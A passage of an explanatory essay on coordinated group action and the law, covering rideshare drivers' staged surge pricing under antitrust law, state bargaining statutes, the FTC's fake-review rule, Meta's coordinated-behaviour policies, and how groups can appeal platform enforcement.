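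A staged surge also raises the questions of whether the drivers made an agreement and whether the exemption covers it. The Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing applies to agreements, and when demand is high a driver may gain by logging off whatever the others do. Drivers who each worked that out alone would have made no agreement. The drivers at Reagan National, though, arranged to switch off together. They could reply that their complaint was about pay, which the exemption protects. But they changed the price to the public, and nobody was negotiating with Uber or Lyft at the time, so their claim seems weaker than the jockeys' claim.

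### The Federal Trade Commission takes the drivers' side, for now

On 14 January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, adopted the reasoning of the jockeys' case in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*. The FTC said it would not challenge contractors who provide labour and act together for better pay or conditions. In its view, the deciding factor is whether the dispute concerns compensation for work. It distinguished the truckers and fishermen as pursuing a business interest.

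The statement offers drivers limited protection. It does not bind private plaintiffs or other agencies, so a company or a rider could still sue. According to the statement, no court had yet decided whether the exemption covers organising by gig workers.

Critics objected to the policy's substance. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Last-Minute Biden Labor-Antitrust Initiatives May ‘Have No Future’* (2025) warned that it could weaken competition and hurt consumers without really helping workers. An essay in the Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* argued that it contradicted about a century of case law. That overstates the case, since the jockeys' decision was less than three years old and the Supreme Court had declined to review it. But the older decisions leave room for the opposite reading.

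Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson objected to adopting a new policy days before a change of president and didn't discuss the legal argument (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025, joined by Holyoak). He now chairs the agency (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Digital Policy Alert's *Worker classification and protection regulation for independent contractors and gig workers* lists the policy statement as adopted and records no withdrawal. Drivers would still be unwise to rely on it, because a commission can change its enforcement policy much more easily than Congress can change a law.

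The question may soon matter to more people. In November 2026, the Department of Labor issued a new rule on who counts as an independent contractor under wage law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) said the rule would let companies hire contractors "with confidence". The rule doesn't change antitrust law, but every worker a company classifies as a contractor has a less certain right to act with others than an employee does.

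### Seattle tries to legalise bargaining

A government can also protect drivers by regulating the market itself. In 2015, Seattle passed an ordinance that would have let drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft choose a representative and bargain over pay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued. A lower court dismissed its antitrust claims, but the Ninth Circuit revived them in *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018).

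The court relied on *state-action immunity*. A state may replace competition with regulation if it declares that policy clearly and, where private parties set the terms, actively supervises them. Seattle's own approval wasn't enough, because Washington State had never clearly authorised drivers to fix the fees they paid for ride referrals and didn't supervise the bargaining. The court rejected the Chamber's separate argument that federal labour law barred the ordinance.

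The case never reached a final judgment on the antitrust claims. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle*, the city removed pay from the permitted subjects in 2019 and never put the ordinance into effect. The two sides agreed to end the case in April 2020. By then the city had turned to a minimum pay standard. The City of Seattle's *City, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Rasier LLC Agree to Dismiss Collective Negotiations* (2020) describes this standard as at least the local minimum wage for large employers, plus benefits and expenses. Such regulation raises pay without requiring an agreement among drivers, so it avoids the antitrust problem.

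### Three states write around the problem

Massachusetts, California and Illinois have since passed laws that let drivers bargain across the whole industry while remaining contractors. The laws cover about 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts, 800,000 in California and 100,000 in Illinois, according to *New Illinois Law Continues Momentum for Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining* from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports them. Massachusetts voters approved the system in November 2024, and in May 2026 the App Drivers Union there became the first certified union of its kind. It had the backing of 32% of active drivers, above the required 25%, according to GBH's *Mass. rideshare drivers become first in the U.S. to unionize* (2026).

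The California and Illinois laws seem designed to meet the conditions that Seattle failed to meet. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) declares that the benefits of negotiated agreements outweigh their effect on competition, and claims immunity for activities that the law authorises or regulates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act*, which the governor signed in August 2026, lets an arbitrator set terms if the two sides can't agree, and requires the state's Department of Labor to approve every agreement before it takes effect.

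Neither law clearly protects a staged surge. Both give drivers the right to "concerted activities" for bargaining or "mutual aid or protection", and a group log-off to raise pay could fit those words. But the Illinois law has no express rule on strikes or log-offs, and it leaves each company in exclusive control of its pricing and algorithm. The state also would not be supervising a fare that drivers in an airport car park pushed up in five minutes. A union that called a log-off during stalled pay talks would have a much better argument. *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Sign Up for Unionization* (MacDonald and Ring, 2026) notes that these state systems raise significant legal questions that no court has tested.

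Fong also doubts the approach, but because it may legitimise a business model that denies drivers a minimum wage. The alternative is to make drivers employees first. British Columbia changed its law in 2023, and in April 2026 about 1,000 Uber drivers in the city of Victoria won a union contract.

The European Union has gone further than US federal law. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines treat self-employed people who work alone through digital labour platforms as comparable to workers, so their collective agreements on working conditions fall outside EU competition law. The guidelines protect bargaining more clearly than they protect a surprise log-off by workers who aren't seeking an agreement.

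### Fake reviews and sincere critics

The law on reviews relies mainly on the tests of identity and truth. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, announced in August 2024 and effective that October, forbids businesses to write, sell or buy reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection, and the sale of fake followers and views. A court can impose a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

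Coordination alone doesn't break the rule. The people who filled Masterpiece Cakeshop's page with opinions about its court case didn't break it if they were real, unpaid and didn't pretend to have bought a cake, no matter how many of them a campaigner had recruited. A rival bakery that paid for the same reviews would have broken it. The rule's ban on fake reviews applies to businesses, so it mostly wouldn't cover someone who invented a bad meal out of spite, though the restaurant might be able to sue for defamation.

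The rule also protects people who write negative reviews. A company may not use groundless legal threats or intimidation to get those reviews removed, and it may not hide them on its own site while implying that it shows every review.

Review sites can be stricter than the law. Yelp acted against the shop that gave a free treat for a review, although the FTC's ban on paid opinions may not cover the offer if customers could write whatever they liked. Yelp also wants reviews to come from firsthand experience, so it can remove a sincere protest review that the FTC would leave alone.

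Enforcement under the rule began in December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. A warning letter isn't a finding that a company broke the rule, so we can learn little from the letters about how well the rule deters fake reviews.

Britain and the EU put more of the burden on review sites than the US does, since the US rule largely exempts sites that only host other people's reviews. Since April 2025, UK law has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, and the competition regulator can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. EU law also bans fake reviews and requires traders that show reviews to explain whether and how they check that the reviews come from real customers. The British approach is likely to catch more fakes, but the threat of a large fine also gives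 sites a reason to remove genuine reviews that look suspicious.

### Meta and the problem of authentic groups

Facebook, now part of Meta, based its policy on the identity test. From 2018 it used the term *coordinated inauthentic behavior* for groups working together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. This let the company remove a network of false accounts without judging whether the network's posts were true or its politics acceptable.

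The line was never as clear as the term suggests. In a 2020 Slate essay, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek asked what the term meant, just after teenagers and K-pop fans had boasted of reserving tickets for a Donald Trump rally they didn't plan to attend. They were real people, but their requests were insincere, much like those of Walz's fifty customers. Douek objected that such a vague category leaves platforms to decide which coordination is acceptable, with little outside scrutiny.

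The policy also missed harmful groups of real people. In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published an internal Facebook report on the movement to overturn the 2020 US election. According to the report, the company had little policy on coordinated harm by authentic users. Staff had assessed groups and pages one at a time, much as a per-request check assesses requests, and acted only on those that crossed a threshold, so they were slow to see the movement as a whole.

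In September 2021, Facebook announced that it would also act against "coordinated social harm", meaning networks of mostly real users who organise to break its rules and cause harm. It began with fewer than 150 accounts, pages and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions, and said it was not banning all Querdenken content. Later that year it removed a network in Italy and France that had harassed doctors and journalists, and one in Vietnam that had filed false complaints to get activists' accounts closed.

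The change made Douek's objection more serious. Real members of a protest movement have a stronger claim to stay on the site than false accounts do, and may have broken no rule themselves. Protest movements also coordinate by nature, and some of their members will behave badly. If a company can punish the whole network for what those members do, it can silence the others. Facebook defended the policy by saying that it required systematic violations, not just a shared cause.

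In 2025, Meta's published rule on inauthentic behaviour still focused on deception and treated networks built around false accounts as the most serious kind. Separate rules on account integrity allowed Meta to act against networks that coordinate to break its other standards. Meta therefore has no obvious ground to remove real people who each do only what the standards allow, even when the combined effect is harmful. This gap may be deliberate. Meta can still limit the effect, for example by slowing the spread of their posts.

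### Who should decide, and how can a group appeal?

Operators can best judge identity because they hold the logs. They are also the only ones who can act within minutes, so it makes sense for them to impose brief, reversible measures such as a freeze on new reviews. They are poorly placed to decide whether drivers deserve more money or whether a boycott is fair. Those decisions belong with legislatures, courts and labour boards, particularly when the operator is a party to the dispute. The state bargaining laws are an attempt at this division, in which the companies keep their algorithms and a public body oversees bargaining over pay.

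Appeals matter more here than for single violations, because the evidence against each person depends partly on what other people did. In Illinois, an agreement between drivers and companies must normally provide for written reasons when a company closes a driver's account, an appeals process and the right to a union representative. A Ninth Circuit panel backed Seattle's law on closing app workers' accounts against a free-speech challenge from Uber and Instacart, and Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* reports that the companies asked the court to reconsider.

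EU law gives users broader rights. Under the Digital Services Act, most platforms must explain why they removed a post or suspended an account, and larger ones must offer a free complaint process that isn't fully automated. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. A separate directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

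These procedures mostly deal with one account at a time, which works for someone a monitor has matched with strangers by accident but less well for a real group. A reviewer who looks only at one driver's record will see a person who logged off for two minutes, and will either reinstate everyone or trust the monitor. The reviewer needs the evidence about the whole group to judge the case properly, and the driver needs it too. But full disclosure would expose other people's data and show attackers how the monitor works.

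A platform could disclose less and still give people enough information to respond. It could tell each member which actions matched, over what period and roughly how many accounts were involved, and let the members appeal together. It would also help if a representative could see more of the evidence in confidence. Drivers with a certified union could have such a representative, but reviewers and customers of an AI service usually have no one in that role.
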